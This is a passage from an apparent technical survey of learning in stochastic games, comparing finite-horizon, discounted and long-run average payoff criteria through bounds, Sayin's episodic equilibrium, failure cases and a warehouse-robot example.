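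The players' average regret against any fixed stationary strategy shrinks like 1/√T over T stages, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike in Qin and Etesami's earlier algorithm, the players need no common signal telling them when to update. But the result requires each player to have a separate chain that mixes fast under every strategy and regularly visits all of that player's states.

Deadlines and discounts also bound total payoffs. If stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a total over H stages is at most H and a discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ). A designer can use these bounds to set optimistic initial estimates and safety margins before collecting any data. With average payoffs, the corresponding quantity is the span of the bias function, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities. DONQ-learning still needs a bound on the diameter, even with its artificial discount.

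Finally, a deadline lets proofs use backward induction. Mu and colleagues rely on this for an algorithm in which players treat each combination of state and stage as a separate matrix game. The players adjust their strategies at every visit but keep their estimates of future payoffs fixed over blocks of visits. They need on the order of SAH⁵/ε² episodes to reach an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, where S is the largest number of states at any stage, A is the largest number of actions any player has, and H is the number of stages per episode.

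Proofs about average payoffs can't rely on a last stage or a contraction. Roch and Wang report the consequences for robust games, where an earlier proof that the robust average-payoff equation has a solution was wrong even in the one-player case, and later convergence proofs relied on it. They give a new proof for games where every state can be reached from every other state under all strategies and all permitted transition probabilities.

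### Carrying results from deadlines to discounts

Researchers can often turn a finite-horizon result into a discounted one by ignoring late payoffs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the cut-off:

H = [1/(1 − γ)] × ln[2/((1 − γ)ε)].

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the game can be cut off at a stage H after which the remaining payoffs add at most ε/2 to the discounted total. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, H is 760. The finite-horizon algorithm then applies if the state includes the stage number.

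Yorulmaz and colleagues use the same method to obtain their quasi-polynomial guarantee. Their finite-horizon algorithm needs roughly (1/ε)^(H + 1/3) episodes to reach accuracy ε, which is exponential in the horizon H. For a fixed discount factor γ, however, H only has to grow like the logarithm of 1/ε, so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε.

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) recommends discounted games over finite-horizon ones when the horizon is long, because a finite-horizon strategy may need a different rule for each state at every stage. With 10 states and 10,000 stages, that is up to 100,000 rules, compared with 10 for a stationary strategy.

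No finite number of early stages determines the long-run average, so there is no cut-off after which later payoffs can be ignored. A discounted or finite-horizon game can still approximate the average if the starting state has only a limited effect on the total payoff.

### How small the discount rate must be

Consider a zero-sum game in which the average value J is the same from every state and the optimality equation has a solution with bias function h. Let D be the span of h. If player 1 plays optimally in the matrix games of that equation, then at every stage t

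E[rₜ] ≥ J + E[h(sₜ)] − E[h(sₜ₊₁)].

Now multiply by λγᵗ⁻¹, where λ = 1 − γ, and add up all stages. These weights sum to 1, so the J terms add up to J. For t ≥ 2, the bias E[h(sₜ)] appears once with weight λγᵗ⁻¹ and once with weight −λγᵗ⁻², which leaves −λ²γᵗ⁻². Player 1's discounted payoff, multiplied by λ, is therefore at least

J + λ[h(s₁) − h̄],

where h̄ is a weighted average of the expected biases from stage 2 onwards. The term in brackets is at least −D, so player 1 secures at least J − λD. By the same argument, player 2 can hold player 1 to J + λD. The discounted value therefore differs from the average value by at most λD.

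If the span is 100, this bound requires λ = 0.0001 to keep the error to at most 0.01. A machine that breaks with probability 0.1 has a span of 10/11 if its owner always repairs it, so λ = 0.01 is enough. At that λ, the discounted payoff is 0.910 from the good state and 0.901 from the broken one, and the average payoff is 0.909.

A stationary strategy that is optimal in the discounted game for this λ also guarantees a long-run average of at least J − λD, because the average payoff is a weighted average of the rescaled discounted payoffs from different states.

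With general payoffs, we must also consider what a player could gain by deviating. Jin and colleagues define the mixing time t_mix as the number of stages after which the state probabilities are close to their long-run values, whatever stationary strategies the players use. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the discounted and average payoffs of every profile differ by at most 3λt_mix.

Setting λ = ε/(9t_mix) makes the difference between discounted and average payoffs at most ε/3. Suppose no player can gain more than ε/3 by deviating in the discounted game. Switching to average payoffs can lower the equilibrium payoff by ε/3 and raise the payoff from deviating by ε/3, so no player can then gain more than ε by deviating. With a mixing time of 100 and ε = 0.01, λ is about 0.000011.

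Roch and Wang prove a similar result for irreducible robust games and state that it lets researchers use the tools for discounted games. But learning a good approximation can take many samples. With D = 100, a deadline of 10,000 stages also gives an error of at most 0.01 per stage. Li and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of H⁴SAB/ε² samples, where S is the number of states, A and B are the players' numbers of actions, and ε is the error in the total over H stages. With 10 states and two actions per player, an error of 0.01 per stage requires about 4 × 10¹³ samples. The bound applies only after about SABH¹⁰ samples, which is 4 × 10⁴¹ here.

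By comparison, PSRL-ZSG works with the average directly. If B, its bound on the bias span, is 100, the expression in its guarantee falls to 0.01 per stage after about 4 × 10¹⁰ stages. The two guarantees are of different kinds, and these figures omit constants and logarithmic factors. Still, an easily proved approximation can lead to a much worse learning guarantee.

### Sayin's episodic equilibrium

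*Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2023) approximates endless play by repeating a finite game. The players divide time into episodes of M stages, find an equilibrium of the M-stage game and use it in every episode. Each episode begins in the state where the previous one ended. A player's strategy depends on the current state and the stage of the episode. Sayin calls an equilibrium in such strategies an episodic equilibrium.

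For one player, let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest expected totals over an episode, depending on the starting state. Suppose that no deviation within a single episode gains this player more than η. Sayin proves that with average payoffs, no deviation from the repeated strategies gains more than

(δ + η)/M per stage.

The player can gain at most η within each episode and at most δ more by starting the next episode in a better state.

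In the equilibrium of the M-stage game, the two fishing boats fish lightly until the last stage and then fish hard. Starting with a full stock instead of a poor one adds exactly 3 to a boat's total, so δ = 3. With M = 10, the bound on the gain from deviating is 0.3 per stage. The actual gain is only 0.02 per stage, because a boat that also fishes lightly at the last stage loses 1 but gains 1.2 at the start of the next episode.

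Repeating the 10-stage equilibrium gives each boat an average of 2.56, compared with 2.7 if both always fish lightly. With 100-stage episodes, the average is 2.686. Sayin remarks that δ tends to 0 for long episodes in irreducible games, but δ is always 3 for the boats. The error still tends to 0 as episodes get longer, because the bound divides δ by M.

This approach lets a learner use backward induction even though play never ends. Sayin gives learning rules that come close to an episodic equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players have the same payoffs. The method works for average payoffs, for discounted payoffs, and when one player discounts and another does not.

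### When the approximation fails

The bounds are useful only if the starting state has a limited effect. Suppose one absorbing state gives a payoff of 0 per stage and another gives 1. Total payoffs over an episode of M stages then differ by δ = M, so Sayin's bound on the gain from deviating is at least 1 per stage, however long the episodes are. The optimality equation with a single J also has no solution, so the bound λD does not apply.

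Jin and colleagues' bound allows several absorbing states, but it requires one mixing time that holds for all stationary strategies. It therefore doesn't cover the machine that never breaks after its first repair. An owner who repairs with probability x at each stage takes 1/x stages on average to make the first repair, and this grows without limit as x approaches 0.

The Big Match fails the same condition, because player 1 can play top with an arbitrarily small probability. Its discounted value equals its long-run value at every discount rate, but the strategies that are optimal for player 1 under discounting guarantee nothing in the long run. In Sorin's variant, even the discounted equilibrium payoffs differ from the long-run ones, however small the discount rate λ is.

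A smaller λ reduces the error in Hide or run, but the game's value depends on √λ, so making the error ten times smaller requires a λ a hundred times smaller.

### Reasons to use the average

Discounting is the right model when early payoffs are worth more, for example because money earns interest, or when the task may end at random. In these cases the discount factor is part of the problem, and the long-run average would only approximate the true objective. But many tasks continue indefinitely, with no reason to prefer early payoffs. Roch and Wang give warehouse robots, communication networks and energy trading as examples, and argue that the average is a more natural measure of performance in such systems. Zhang and Mu make a similar argument, citing Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook.

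Using discounting or a deadline instead of the long-run average can change what the players learn to do. Suppose a team of warehouse robots earns 0.5 per stage with the current shelf layout. The robots could spend 200 stages rearranging the shelves, earning nothing during that time, and then earn 1 per stage forever. With γ = 0.99, the rescaled discounted payoff from rearranging is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134, which is less than the 0.5 from keeping the current layout. The robots therefore do better under discounting by leaving the shelves as they are, which gives a long-run average of 0.5, while rearranging would give 1.

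More data would not correct this, because leaving the shelves alone is optimal for γ = 0.99. Rearranging is optimal only when γ is above about 0.9965. A designer who knows that the work takes 200 stages can choose a suitable γ, but learners in an unknown game may have to discover how far ahead to plan.
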